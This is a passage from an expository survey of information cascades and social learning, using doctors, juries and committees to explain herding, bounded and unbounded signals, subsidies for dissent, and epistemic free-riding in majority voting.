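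Payments can also make people's choices reveal their private signals, but only if the payments are the right size. Blum and colleagues consider a community that has wrongly settled on a modest option over a more ambitious one. A large subsidy for the ambitious option makes everyone choose it, so their choices reveal nothing about their signals, and people return to the modest option when the payments stop. A small subsidy changes nobody's choice. A subsidy in between sways only those whose own signals favour the ambitious option, so their choices give others evidence, and the community can keep choosing that option after the subsidy ends.

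### Chance beginnings and sudden reversals

If the first two tests are positive and the next hundred are negative, all 102 doctors say "infected". If two of the negative tests come first, they all say "healthy". Economists call this path dependence because the outcome depends on the order of the test results as well as on the results overall. Two groups with the same competence may therefore settle on opposite answers.

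In a 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the removal of children's tonsils may be an example of herding. The operation became routine without controlled studies to support it. In 1938, the rate of tonsil removal was half the national average in some English regions and three times the average in others. Investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. This variation fits the herding model, but it does not show that doctors ignored their own evidence, since training together could also have given them the same habit.

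Herds in this model are also fragile. A thousand more diagnoses of "infected" add no information to the first two, so confidence stays at 0.753 under the coin rule. If a laboratory then announces a negative result from a test with an accuracy of only 0.57, the next doctor whose own test is negative will say "healthy". If doctors follow their own tests in a tie, the laboratory's test must be at least as accurate as a doctor's to have this effect.

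Repeated public announcements can make a correct cascade much more likely. In one of the 1992 paper's calculations, signals are correct with probability 0.75, and the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

Doubt about whether the facts have changed can have a similar effect to new evidence. Suppose that each person's signal is right 90 percent of the time and that, after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 5 percent chance that the right answer has switched. The paper finds that the herd then has a more than 9 percent chance of reversing, nearly twice the chance that the right answer has switched.

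### A better first doctor, or an early announcement

Much depends on the first choices, but a more competent first doctor does not always help. If Ines's test has accuracy 0.71 and everyone else's has 0.70, Jonas should follow her even when his own test disagrees. Everyone after him does the same, so the herd is right with probability 0.71.

If the accuracy of Ines's test is 0.69 instead, Jonas goes by his own test. Later doctors then learn both results, and the herd's long-run reliability is 0.804. Raising the accuracy of Ines's test from 0.69 to 0.71 therefore lowers later doctors' long-run reliability by more than nine percentage points. The survey calls people with better signals "fashion leaders". A fashion leader who goes first makes the herd more reliable only if their own signal is more reliable than the herd would otherwise have been, so a slight advantage is not enough.

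A public announcement has the same effect. If a laboratory with accuracy 0.71 reports before anyone has spoken, even Ines ignores her own test. She and Jonas each gain one percentage point of accuracy, but everyone from Karim onwards is less accurate than without the report.

Even an announcement too weak to start a cascade can do harm. In an example from the 1992 paper, people decide whether to adopt something that costs 0.555 and is worth either 1 or 0. Each person's private signal can be bad, middling or good. Without an announcement, the first person rejects only after a bad signal, so the second person can infer that signal from a rejection. Now suppose a public announcement is right 51 percent of the time. If it is unfavourable, the first person also rejects after a middling signal, and the second person can no longer tell whether a rejection followed a bad signal or a middling one.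 The second person loses more information this way than the announcement provides, and their expected gain falls by about a quarter.

These results concern announcements made before a cascade. Once a cascade has started, choices already reveal nothing, so new public evidence cannot make them less informative. The 1992 paper therefore concludes that new public evidence at that stage benefits everyone, at least if all private signals are equally good.

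### Why some overconfidence helps

In a tie, a doctor who follows her own test is right just as often as one who tosses a coin, but only her diagnosis shows the others what the test found. Suppose Jonas slightly overrates his test, so he always follows it when it conflicts with Ines's diagnosis. He is still right 70 percent of the time. If the others know about his bias and still toss coins themselves, the herd's reliability rises from 0.753 to 0.806. If every doctor shared his bias and followed their own test in ties, it would reach 0.845.

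Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, model a group in which some overconfident people, the "entrepreneurs", ignore the herd. Greater overconfidence leads them to make more mistakes, but they also reveal information to everyone else. The best proportion of entrepreneurs balances these two effects and depends on the size of the group, among other things.

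In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) calculated how many people in a group need to follow only their own signals. In their model, nobody knows who these people are, but others can still learn from how often people dissent. If signals are 70 percent accurate, those who follow only their own signals dissent from a wrong herd 70 percent of the time and from a correct one only 30 percent of the time.

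Under the best policy, the chance that a person ignores the herd is inversely proportional to their place in line. If each person choosing alone would be right with probability 0.7, Peres and colleagues' formula gives a chance of about 24/*t* for the person in place *t*, and 1 for the first few people. Roughly 110 people in a line of 1,000 would then choose independently, and 280 in a line of a million. In a long line, the person in place *t* would be wrong with probability about 7/*t*. If people never ignored the herd, or stopped doing so too soon, a wrong cascade could last for ever. If a fixed share of people always ignored it, they would continue to be wrong as often as anyone choosing alone.

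A low opinion of others can have a similar benefit. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, study people who sometimes receive very strong signals but misjudge how often others do. If they underrate others slightly, contrary choices break wrong herds sooner, and the expected total number of mistakes is finite even if the line of people never ends. If they underrate others too much, no herd lasts, not even a correct one. If they overrate others, wrong herds can become permanent. Even when condescension is mild, each person would choose better with a correct view of others, so people gain only from their predecessors' condescension.

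### Signals that never reach the votes

Suppose a statistician has the complete record of 1,000 diagnoses, in order, and knows the doctors' competence and how they deal with ties. If all 1,000 doctors said "infected", the probability of infection under the coin rule is still only 0.753. Someone who treated the diagnoses as independent would be practically certain of infection.

Unlike the votes in the opinion leader's crowd, the last 998 doctors' diagnoses did not depend on the results of their own tests. No system of weights or correction for correlation can therefore recover the evidence from those tests.

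However, the doctors' test results may still exist, and if the statistician can ask for those instead of diagnoses, the group's full evidence becomes available again. The statistician has to ask while the doctors still have a reason to test. The 2021 survey points out that if private evidence takes even a little money or effort to obtain, people eventually stop collecting it, because they expect to follow the others anyway.

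### Letting juniors speak first

Some courts have tried to limit the influence of early speakers. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. The survey reports that US Navy courts still use a similar order.

Suppose a panel has a senior judge with competence 0.8 and two juniors with competence 0.7, all judging independently given the state. If the senior speaks first, both juniors should follow, and the panel is right with probability 0.80. If the juniors speak first and trust their own judgement in a tie, the probability is 0.826, the same as if all three voted separately, and no other rule does better for these judges. But if the second junior tosses a coin whenever their own judgement conflicts with the first junior's vote, the probability falls to 0.763, which is worse than letting the senior speak first.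 Judges who care more about the panel's verdict than their own record may vote differently.

On a larger bench, the juniors can form a herd before the senior speaks. Once two juniors have agreed, each using their own judgement, a third junior should follow them, and so should a senior whose competence is below 0.845. According to the survey, even having juniors speak first usually leads to a cascade, unless later speakers are better informed than all the earlier ones combined. Seven judges of competence 0.7 who speak in turn reach a correct majority verdict with probability at most 0.834, compared with 0.874 if they write down their verdicts before anyone speaks.

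The 1992 paper similarly suggests that a patient who wants a second opinion may be better off not telling the second doctor about the first diagnosis. Two matching diagnoses are right with probability 0.845 if the doctors judge separately, but 0.753 if the second doctor knows the first diagnosis and tosses a coin when their own evidence conflicts with it.

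## When people who watch each other do find the truth

A wrong diagnosis can spread down the line of doctors for ever because no single test can outweigh two matching diagnoses at the start. If a few doctors had much stronger evidence, one of them would eventually contradict a wrong herd, and the others would have good reason to listen.

### Evidence that can break a herd

Signals are *bounded* if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move the odds, and *unbounded* if there is no limit, so that somebody may receive a signal strong enough to outweigh any given odds. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, made this distinction central to the theory of herding. Their main result, as stated in a 1996 version of the paper, is that wrong herds can arise if and only if signals are bounded. The result assumes that there are two possible states,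 that signals are independent given the state, and that everyone sees all earlier choices and wants the same thing.

Suppose each doctor reads a scan instead of running a yes-or-no test. The scan alone gives the doctor some probability that the patient is infected, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A doctor who relies only on the scan is right with probability 0.75. In a supplement to a paper on the speed of learning, Rosenberg and Vieille work out what happens when such people choose in turn.

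If the first 99 doctors all say "infected", the odds of infection are 199 to 1. The hundredth doctor will say "healthy" only if the scan alone implies a probability of infection below 0.005. This happens 1 percent of the time if the patient is healthy, but only once in 40,000 if the patient is infected. A diagnosis of "healthy" therefore divides the odds by 399, to about 2 to 1 against infection. One dissenter outweighs 99 colleagues because everyone knows the dissenter must have had very strong evidence. Another "infected" would only have raised the odds from 199 to 1 to 201 to 1.

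No doctor in this line is ever in a cascade, because each would dissent if their scan were clear enough. A herd still forms eventually, and it is always correct.

Even strong evidence may not lead people to the truth if they want different things. Smith and Sørensen show that beliefs can then settle at a point where nobody learns anything from past choices. For example, if some diners want spicy food and others want mild food, a restaurant may attract the same share of customers whichever kind it serves. Jurors who all want the correct verdict do not have this problem.

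With more than two states, the condition on signals can sometimes be weaker. Suppose an infection may be mild, moderate or severe, and doctors measure it with normally distributed errors. No reading can make a doctor almost certain that the infection is moderate, but a very high reading can almost rule out a mild infection, and a very low one can almost rule out a severe infection. Kartik, Lee and colleagues prove in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2024) that being able to rule out states in one direction at a time is enough if people's preferences are also ordered, so that stronger treatment becomes more attractive as the infection gets worse.

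### Answers with more than two grades

Bounded signals cause fewer errors when people can express more than "yes" or "no". If each doctor has a test that is right 70% of the time and states an exact probability of infection, later doctors can infer every earlier test result. The twenty-first doctor is therefore right as often as a majority of 21 people voting separately.

Even a coarse probability scale recovers most of the accuracy lost when doctors answer only yes or no. Suppose doctors round their probabilities to the nearest 10 percent. When positive tests lead by four, a doctor with another positive test says 100 percent and one with a negative test says 90 percent, so others can still infer the result. Both say 100 percent only once the lead reaches five, and the herd that then forms is right with probability 0.986. With yes-or-no answers, a herd starts at a lead of two and is right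 with probability 0.845 at best.

A patient or a court often needs a yes-or-no decision, but the people who prepare it can still say how confident they are.

### Who needs to see whom

People seldom see everyone who chose before them. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) let each person see only some predecessors, possibly chosen at random. They asked under what conditions the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 for people later in the sequence.

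With unbounded signals, people find the truth in almost any network. The exception is a network with an "excessively influential" group, which is a fixed, finite set of people who may be the only ones that infinitely many others see. If every later doctor sees only the first ten diagnoses, for example, later evidence never circulates. Networks without such a group have what Acemoglu and colleagues call expanding observations. It is enough for each person to see only the previous person, or one predecessor chosen at random. The network need not be connected. People in odd and even places could form two separate lines, and both lines would learn the truth.

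Even this limited contact is enough because a person can always copy a predecessor and be right just as often. Someone with unbounded signals can do better by following their own evidence when it is stronger and copying otherwise. In the scan example, if one doctor errs with probability *x*, a successor who sees only that doctor's diagnosis errs with probability *x* − *x*². The error probability falls from 0.25 for the first doctor to 0.19, 0.15 and 0.13 for the next three, and approaches zero as more doctors follow.

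A few famous people whom everybody watches may slow learning but do not prevent it, provided that people also see more recent choices. This result assumes that people are Bayesian reasoners who know whose choices they are seeing and can allow for the famous people's influence on everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model by Smith and Sørensen, in which people do not know whom they have observed and learning fails if anyone is overrepresented.

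With bounded signals, people in most of the common networks fail to find the truth, but some networks succeed because a few people see very little. Suppose each doctor has a 5 percent chance of working in isolation, while the rest see all earlier diagnoses without knowing which came from isolated colleagues. As in the model of Peres and colleagues, the rest can tell from the rate of dissent whether the herd is right. If tests are 70 percent accurate, a randomly chosen doctor has a 98.5 percent chance of being right in the long run, and the majority is almost certainly right.

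For individual accuracy to approach 1 as well, the chance of isolation has to shrink gradually down the line, as the chance of ignoring the herd did in their policy. People who ignored the herd gave up some of their own accuracy to help others, but isolated doctors lose nothing by following their own test, because it is the best evidence they have.

### How many mistakes on the way

A line of people may reach the truth only after many of them have chosen wrongly. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, call learning *efficient* if the expected total number of wrong choices in an endless line is finite.

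As Arieli and colleagues point out, this is a stricter requirement than having only finitely many people choose wrongly. A quantity can be finite in every case and still have an infinite average if very large values are common enough. In the scan example with all earlier diagnoses visible, the probability that the first *n* doctors are all wrong is about 1/(π*n*), or 3 percent for ten doctors and 0.3 percent for a hundred. This probability falls so slowly that the average number of wrong diagnoses before the first correct one is infinite.

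Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a person's own evidence, taken alone, puts the probability of infection at *x* or less. If the signals treat the two states symmetrically, learning is efficient exactly when

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{F(x)}\,dx < \infty$$

On average, 1/*F*(*x*) people have to choose before one of them has evidence that strong against infection. The integral is finite only if 1/*F*(*x*) does not grow too quickly as *x* approaches zero.

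In many models *F*(*x*) is roughly proportional to *x*^α for small *x*, and a larger α makes very strong evidence rarer. Learning is efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. The scans have α = 1, the smallest value at which learning is inefficient. Learning from measurements with normally distributed errors is also inefficient, because extreme readings are so rare that *F*(*x*) shrinks faster than any power of *x* as *x* approaches 0.

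The criterion is the same whether people see all earlier choices or only the last one. In the second case, the chance of error follows a simple rule:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - 2\int_0^{x_n} F(q)\,dq$$

Applying it to three kinds of evidence gives these expected numbers of mistakes:

| How often evidence is very strong | Competence alone | First 100 people | First million | Endless line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
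| Often (α = ½) | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sometimes (α = 1, the scans) | 0.75 | 3.2 | 12 | Infinite |
| Seldom (α = 2) | 0.69 | 8.7 | 1,000 | Infinite |

So "inefficient" covers cases as different as 12 and 1,000 mistakes in a million choices. Both are far fewer than the 250,000 or more that people would make on their own.

Unbounded signals guarantee that an endless line of people finds the truth, but the majority in a group of ordinary size is still much more reliable if members judge separately before comparing. If 101 doctors with scans diagnose in turn and hear all earlier diagnoses, the first 51 are all wrong with probability 0.006, which is enough to make the majority wrong. If they diagnosed separately, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten million times.

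Rosenberg and Vieille prove that learning is inefficient for every value of α if each person sees one randomly chosen predecessor instead of the latest one. If the first person makes a mistake, anyone later in the line could still see it. Person *n* has about a 1/*n* chance of seeing it, and the sum of 1/*n* over an endless line is infinite.

### Paying for dissent

In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) examine whether a planner could make learning efficient when α is 1 or more. The planner observes all the choices but not the private signals, decides how much of the record of choices to show each person, and may offer a subsidy for one of the two answers. A correct answer is worth 1 to the person who gives it.

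Disclosure alone never makes learning efficient, at least for signals whose tails follow a power of *x*. This settles, for those signals, a question that Rosenberg and Vieille had left open. Adding subsidies does not help if the expected total offered is finite. For learning to be efficient, the planner has to keep offering subsidies arbitrarily close to 1, the full value of a correct answer, indefinitely.

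The difficulty lies in people's incentives. Someone with precise information about earlier choices will usually be right, but will rely on it so heavily that their choice reveals little about their own evidence. With vaguer information, their choice reveals more but is wrong more often. A subsidy for dissent makes people rely more on their own evidence. But if someone follows the herd despite the subsidy, the herd looks even more trustworthy, and the next person needs a larger subsidy to stay responsive to their own evidence. A planner who could dictate how strong a person's evidence must be before they dissent would avoid this problem and make learning efficient.

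Hiding information can still reduce the number of mistakes, even if that number remains infinite. In one of Brandl and colleagues' examples, almost everybody has a signal that is right with probability 2/3, and a very few people learn the truth. Hiding the first person's choice from the second lowers the chance of a wrong herd from about 1/3 to about 7/27.

The planner can keep the amount paid out as small as it likes, because people collect the subsidy only by dissenting, and few do. In the earlier example of the hundredth doctor, who has seen 99 diagnoses of "infected", a subsidy of 0.5 for saying "healthy" raises the threshold for dissent from 0.005 to 0.015. If the herd is wrong, this triples the chance of dissent, from 1 to 3 percent. Overall, the planner would pay only about once in 2,700 such offers. A health authority could therefore improve learning cheaply, but only if doctors believed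 it would honour every offer.

### Groups that keep receiving evidence

Members of a standing committee make repeated choices. Suppose doctors in different hospitals want to know whether a new strain of bacteria resists a drug. Every day, each doctor runs a new test with an accuracy of 0.7, announces a verdict and sees the others' verdicts. Even a doctor working alone would eventually learn the truth, so the question is how much faster a group learns.

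Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, compare three cases over long periods:

- A doctor alone is wrong on day *t* with a probability that shrinks roughly like *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is 0.087 for these tests.
- If *n* doctors share all their test results, the rate is *n* times as high.
- If they see only one another's verdicts, the rate cannot exceed a fixed limit, however many they are. For these tests the limit is 0.339, or 3.9 times the rate for one doctor.

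Four doctors who share their results will therefore eventually be more reliable than a thousand who share only verdicts. For normally distributed signals, a group that shares only verdicts learns at most four times as fast as one person alone, so four people who share their results are again enough to match it. In a group of *n*, verdicts then transmit at most 4/*n* of the private information.

The cause is a wrong consensus that forms by chance in the first few days. Each doctor needs strong contrary evidence to break it, and it looks more credible each day that nobody does. Harel and colleagues prove that if such a consensus lasts long enough, every member's own tests will almost certainly point clearly to the truth while they all continue to announce the wrong answer. This could not happen in the line of doctors, where each has only one signal and some of those signals are misleading.

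The limit comes from the chance that everyone is wrong together, so it applies to the majority too. Doctors who work separately and then vote avoid it. The majority of seven doctors who never see one another's verdicts is wrong only if at least four of them are, and the probability of this shrinks at about four times the individual rate. That is just above the limit, so seven separate doctors eventually become more accurate than any number who watch one another. With 21 separate doctors, the rate is nearly three times the limit.

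These are long-run rates, but the loss can begin early. In another calculation, Harel and colleagues divide a fixed amount of daily evidence among more and more people. If the group is large enough, everyone will almost certainly repeat the first day's majority verdict for any given number of days afterwards. That verdict is right about 79 percent of the time, while pooling ten days of evidence would give the right answer 99.9 percent of the time.

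Harel and colleagues assume that people always announce the answer they currently think more likely. People might do better if they sometimes announced their latest test result instead, to help the others. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) proves that no such strategy can remove the limit for everyone. The slowest learner's speed stays below a bound that does not depend on the size of the group, whatever the network and whatever strategies its members agree on. A planner who sets everyone's strategy can bring all members close to this bound.

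### Eight people and an urn

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, tested a version of this situation on 606 participants. A computer chose an urn with six balls of one colour and four of another, and participants had to guess the majority colour. In each of 20 rounds, they guessed and then each privately saw a new ball drawn from the urn, which matched the majority colour with probability 0.6. Everyone played ten games in changing groups. Participants earned $20 if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct and $5 if it was wrong.

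The versions differed in what participants saw besides their own draws. The last two columns give the accuracy of ideal Bayesians who make their best guess in every round:

| Participants also saw | Group size | Participants | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 80 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Others' guesses | 4 | 76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Others' guesses | 8 | 136 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Others' draws | 8 | 82 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
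| Others' draws and guesses | 4 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Others' draws and guesses | 8 | 152 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |

People who saw others' guesses were right more often than those who saw only their own draws, by about 5 percentage points in the early rounds and 10 in the later ones. By round 13 they were right more often than that second group was in round 20. Seeing others' draws instead of their guesses helped even more, as the theory predicts.

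People who saw both draws and guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often than those who saw only draws, even though the guesses should have made no difference, since the draws already contain all the evidence. Many participants counted badly when the two colours were nearly level. In those cases, 73 percent of people who saw only draws chose the leading colour, compared with 79 percent of those who also saw guesses. When one colour was well ahead, participants mostly ignored others' guesses. Imitation therefore corrected errors of reasoning, which ideal Bayesians do not make. Majorities were right more than 90 percent of the time in both versions, and 4 percentage points more often when guesses were visible.

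This comparison is imperfect because everyone who saw only draws took part online at one university, while half of those who saw both took part in a laboratory at another. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between the online and laboratory participants who saw both, so the setting is unlikely to explain the result.

People who saw both draws and guesses were right 10 percentage points more often in groups of eight than in groups of four, but group size made no significant difference among people who saw only guesses. The lack of a significant difference resembles the limit that Harel and colleagues derived, although twenty rounds are too few to test a theorem about the long run. Ideal Bayesians who saw only guesses would still have gained 4 or 5 points from the larger group by this stage, so the participants seem to have learned even less from the extra guesses than the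 theory allows.

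## When deferring helps the person and harms the group

Suppose seven doctors, each with a test that is right with probability 0.7, vote on a diagnosis by a show of hands. One of them, Lena, waits until the other six have voted. If she sides with their majority, and uses her own test only when they are tied, she is right with probability 0.874 instead of 0.7.

List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, argue that people who understand Condorcet's theorem will feel this temptation, and that giving in to it can make the theorem inapplicable. They call it free-riding, the economists' term for enjoying what others produce without contributing to it. Their argument has five steps:

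1. Each member is right more often than not, and members judge independently.
2. The majority is therefore right more often than any one member.
3. A member who wants to express a correct judgement should express the majority's.
4. Every member can reason in this way.
5. If they all do, their votes are no longer independent, and the majority loses the reliability that step 2 relied on.

Lena doesn't harm the verdict if she is the only one who waits. Her vote matters only when the others are tied three to three, and then she uses her own test. But her vote makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the others split four to two, she makes it five to two. An observer who thinks everyone relied on their own test will be 92.7 percent confident in the verdict, but the six tests behind it justify only 84.5 percent.

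The panel is right less often when more of its members wait and follow the others. If two of seven doctors follow the majority of the other five, the panel is right with probability 0.837. With four followers the probability falls to 0.784, and with six to 0.70. Each follower is right as often as the panel, so no one does worse by waiting than by judging alone. If the doctors vote one after another and each follows any clear lead in the earlier votes, the result is an information cascade. List and Pettit describe ten jurors, six of whom privately have the right answer. Depending on who votes first, all ten may vote for the right answer or all for the wrong one.

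Free-riding stops benefiting the free rider when too many people do it. If Lena knew that the other six had all copied one colleague, she would do just as well with her own test. This is why List and Pettit distinguish the problem from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the selfish choice is better for each person whatever the others do. Their free rider believes that the others vote honestly, and they concede that people may stop believing this once everyone recognises the temptation to free-ride.

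### Where the argument can fail

Step 5 does not follow if people reveal their own judgements before they defer. Everyone then votes the same way, as the three doctors did after sharing their test results, but the verdict is as reliable as if they had voted separately. Only the margin is lost, so someone who sees just the unanimous vote cannot tell how confident to be in the verdict. With seven doctors, confidence should be 0.7 if the tests split four to three and 0.997 if all seven agree.

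Step 2 requires members to be about equally competent. In the earlier panel of one expert with competence 0.9 and four members with competence 0.6, the expert should not defer even if all four disagree with the expert.

Step 3 depends on what members want. A scientist with a reputation to protect wants to be right personally. A committee member may care only about the committee's decision, but List and Pettit note that such a member can still free-ride if judging carefully takes time and effort. One vote changes the outcome only when the others are tied. If the others all rely on tests of accuracy 0.7, using one's own test instead of tossing a coin raises the group's reliability by 0.037 in a group of seven, 0.006 in a group of 21 and 0.000003 in a group of 101.

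List and Pettit suggest that this effort is also wasted if nobody else makes any, but that depends on what the others do instead. If they all copy the same newspaper, the effort is wasted because one vote can't change the result. If they toss coins separately, they tie more often, so one careful vote improves the majority's chance of being right by more than before, by 0.063 in a group of seven and 0.016 in a group of 101.

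People may also be too stubborn to free-ride. A member who finds that most colleagues disagree with her may decide that they are less able than she had thought, rather than change her mind. List and Pettit call this a "happy flaw" because it keeps votes independent, even though disagreement alone is not a good reason to downgrade colleagues she had rated as her equals. But if the doctors have already shared their test results, the same stubbornness only stops them from using the evidence.

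A more dependable safeguard is to have everyone vote at the same time or in secret, before anyone reveals a view. Members can still talk beforehand if they only raise points that others may have missed and do not say which way they lean. List and Pettit acknowledge that members then cannot challenge one another's judgements and that, in a large committee, they have little reason to think hard about a vote that nobody sees and that will probably not matter. Scientists who publish one after another could not use this method.

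### Which beliefs to give up

Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, defends step 3 for some beliefs but not for others. Suppose you remember a car running a red light, but most of the other witnesses, who had an equally good view, say the light was green. Pettit thinks you should accept that you were probably mistaken. But he thinks someone who believes abortion is gravely wrong should not abandon that belief just because most equally intelligent, informed and impartial people disagree.

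The difference is that many other beliefs are tied to a view about abortion, while almost nothing else depends on the colour of the light. Changing one connected belief on its own may make it clash with the rest. Following the majority on all of them can lead to contradiction, as the doctors can illustrate:

| | Infected? | Allergic to the usual drug? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | No | No |
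| Jonas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karim | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's beliefs are inconsistent even though each doctor's are consistent. Suppose Lena thinks the patient has neither problem. If she defers first about the infection and then adjusts her other beliefs to fit, she ends up believing the patient has only the infection. If she starts with the allergy, she ends up believing the patient has only the allergy.

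Pettit adds that deferring only to large majorities can avoid the contradiction. If 70 percent of a group say that the patient is infected and 70 percent say that the patient is allergic, at least 40 percent must say both. At most 60 percent can then deny that both are true, which is too few for Lena to follow. For three questions linked in this way, any threshold above two thirds avoids the contradiction.

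The contradiction arises only because Lena has to answer each question with yes or no. Suppose the doctors have competence 0.7 on both the infection and the allergy, the two conditions are unrelated, and each has a probability of 0.5 before the doctors vote. After a two-to-one vote for each condition, each has probability 0.7, and the probability that the patient has both is 0.49. Lena can consistently think that each condition is likely but that having both is slightly less likely than not. Pettit's argument is a good reason not to adopt a whole set of majority verdicts as they stand, but it does not show that the majority's opinion is no evidence on such questions.

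### A humble team and a stubborn team

In *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, Skipper imagines a quiz show with two teams of 99 people. On each team, a well-informed captain answers first, the other 98 see the answer, and then they vote. Members of the humble team trust the captain more than themselves, so they all give the captain's answer. Members of the stubborn team ignore the captain and vote for their own initial answers.

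| Captain's competence | Other members' competence | Humble team is right | Stubborn team is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the first row, humility raises an ordinary member's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 but lowers the team's from 0.98 to 0.80. In the second row, it helps both, because the captain is so much better than the others. If ordinary members have competence 0.55, the humble team does better once the captain's competence exceeds about 0.86.

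Skipper's solution is to separate what people believe from how they vote. Members of the humble team can accept the captain's answer as probably right and still vote for the answer they would have given without it. Their beliefs would stay as accurate as before, and their team would be as reliable as the stubborn one.

Following advice can still help the group. If each member had a different reliable adviser, following the advice would make their votes more accurate and keep them independent. Advice can also help when some voters share an adviser. Skipper considers 100 voters with competence 0.55, grouped in pairs, where each pair has its own adviser with competence 0.90. The group is right with probability 0.82 if everyone ignores the advice and 0.999 if everyone follows it. Skipper therefore proposes that voters set advice aside only when the harm from making their votes more dependent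 outweighs the gain in accuracy.

Weighting the votes can beat both ways of voting that this rule compares. With a captain of competence 0.90 and members of competence 0.55, the earlier formula's ideal weights make the captain's vote equal to about 11 members' votes. If the votes are weighted this way and members vote according to their initial opinions, the team is right with probability 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the humble team and 0.86 for the stubborn one.

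Skipper's solution also requires people to remember what they first thought and to vote for an answer they may no longer believe. Writing down an answer before hearing the captain's would solve the memory problem. But members whose pay or reputation depends on their own votes would still have a reason to copy the captain.

### The erratic juror

Members can also make a group less reliable by adopting the others' way of reasoning, even if nobody sees anyone else's vote. Daoust (2022), in *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*, calls this the puzzle of the erratic juror. In one example, a jury faces ordinary questions 65 percent of the time and special ones 35 percent of the time. Regular jurors are nearly always right about ordinary questions but can only guess at special ones. Erratic jurors use unusual methods that fail on ordinary questions but work well on special ones. Jurors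 vote independently given the type of question.

| | Ordinary questions | Special questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular juror | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| An erratic juror | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Majority of five regular jurors | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.825 |
| Majority of three regular and two erratic jurors | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

If the two erratic jurors learn to reason like the others, their own accuracy more than doubles, but the jury's falls from 0.91 to 0.825. On ordinary questions, the three regular jurors could already outvote them, so their improvement adds very little to the jury's accuracy. On special questions, they were the only jurors who did better than chance, and now none do.

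Daoust applies this to the screening of research proposals, where experts often vote separately on which ones deserve a full review. The official in charge may have a good reason to keep a screener with a poor record, but would need to know where that screener does better than the others. In the jury example, the two erratic jurors would make the majority less reliable if they were right on fewer than 56 percent of the special questions.

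### When good methods fail in company

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks define the thesis as two claims, that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. They test both claims in a model without voting, where scientists repeatedly choose among actions, such as medical treatments, and see the results of their own choices and those of certain colleagues. A method succeeds if the probability of choosing a best treatment approaches 1.

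Suppose a doctor tries a treatment at random with probability 1/*n* in round *n*, and otherwise uses the one with the best results so far. Working alone, she eventually learns which treatment is best, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and so she never stops experimenting. Now suppose she experiments less when she has more data, lowering the probability to 1/*n*² if she also sees one colleague's results. These probabilities add up to only about 1.6, so she will soon stop experimenting. If her colleague does the same, both may settle on an inferior treatment that neither would have settled on alone.

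Stubbornness can have the opposite effect. Suppose each doctor tries her favourite treatment with probability 1/*n* and otherwise uses the one with the best results so far. A doctor working alone may never test the best treatment enough to recognise it. But if every treatment is some doctor's favourite and results can spread through the network, the whole group will find the best one.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also found a limit to the thesis. Some methods succeed whatever a scientist's colleagues do, even if they always choose badly. Any group whose members all use such methods will succeed too. Only methods whose success depends on what colleagues do can work for one person and fail for a group. All these results concern the long run, so they do not show how soon a group would find the best treatment.

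### Group size can suit the majority better than its members

Individual and majority accuracy can also respond differently to group size. *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (Bate, Pilgrim and Mann, 2026) models people who gather evidence continuously and decide once they reach a fixed level of confidence. A person deciding alone is right 73 percent of the time. In a group, the first decision immediately gives everyone else new evidence. People whose own evidence leans the same way follow at once, while the rest hold back. The number who follow is further evidence, which may prompt more decisions. Anyone still undecided resumes gathering evidence.

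Typical members are right about 80 percent of the time in groups of 15, and would be right 86.6 percent of the time in an infinitely large group. If the first decision is right, everyone else ends up right too. The first decision is wrong 27 percent of the time, and almost half of the group then follow it. The others notice that most people held back, infer that the first decision was wrong and choose correctly.

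But individual members are most accurate in a group of finite size. Their accuracy exceeds 86.6 percent in groups of more than about 200 people, so it must eventually fall back towards that figure as the group grows. In a larger group, somebody reaches the required confidence sooner. The others then have less evidence of their own and are more likely to follow a mistake. The majority's accuracy keeps rising, because slightly more than half of a very large group resist a wrong first decision.

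The model fits one experiment on human decisions fairly well. According to Bate and colleagues, people were right 74 percent of the time alone and 79 percent in groups of 3 to 17. This supports the predicted gain in small groups, but not the predicted decline in very large ones.

### Voting as if one vote will decide

People who care only about the group's verdict should vote differently from people who want to be right themselves. Their vote matters only if it decides the outcome, so they should assume that it does and consider what that implies about the right answer. In 1996, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that this reasoning can lead people to vote against their own evidence, even under simple majority rule.

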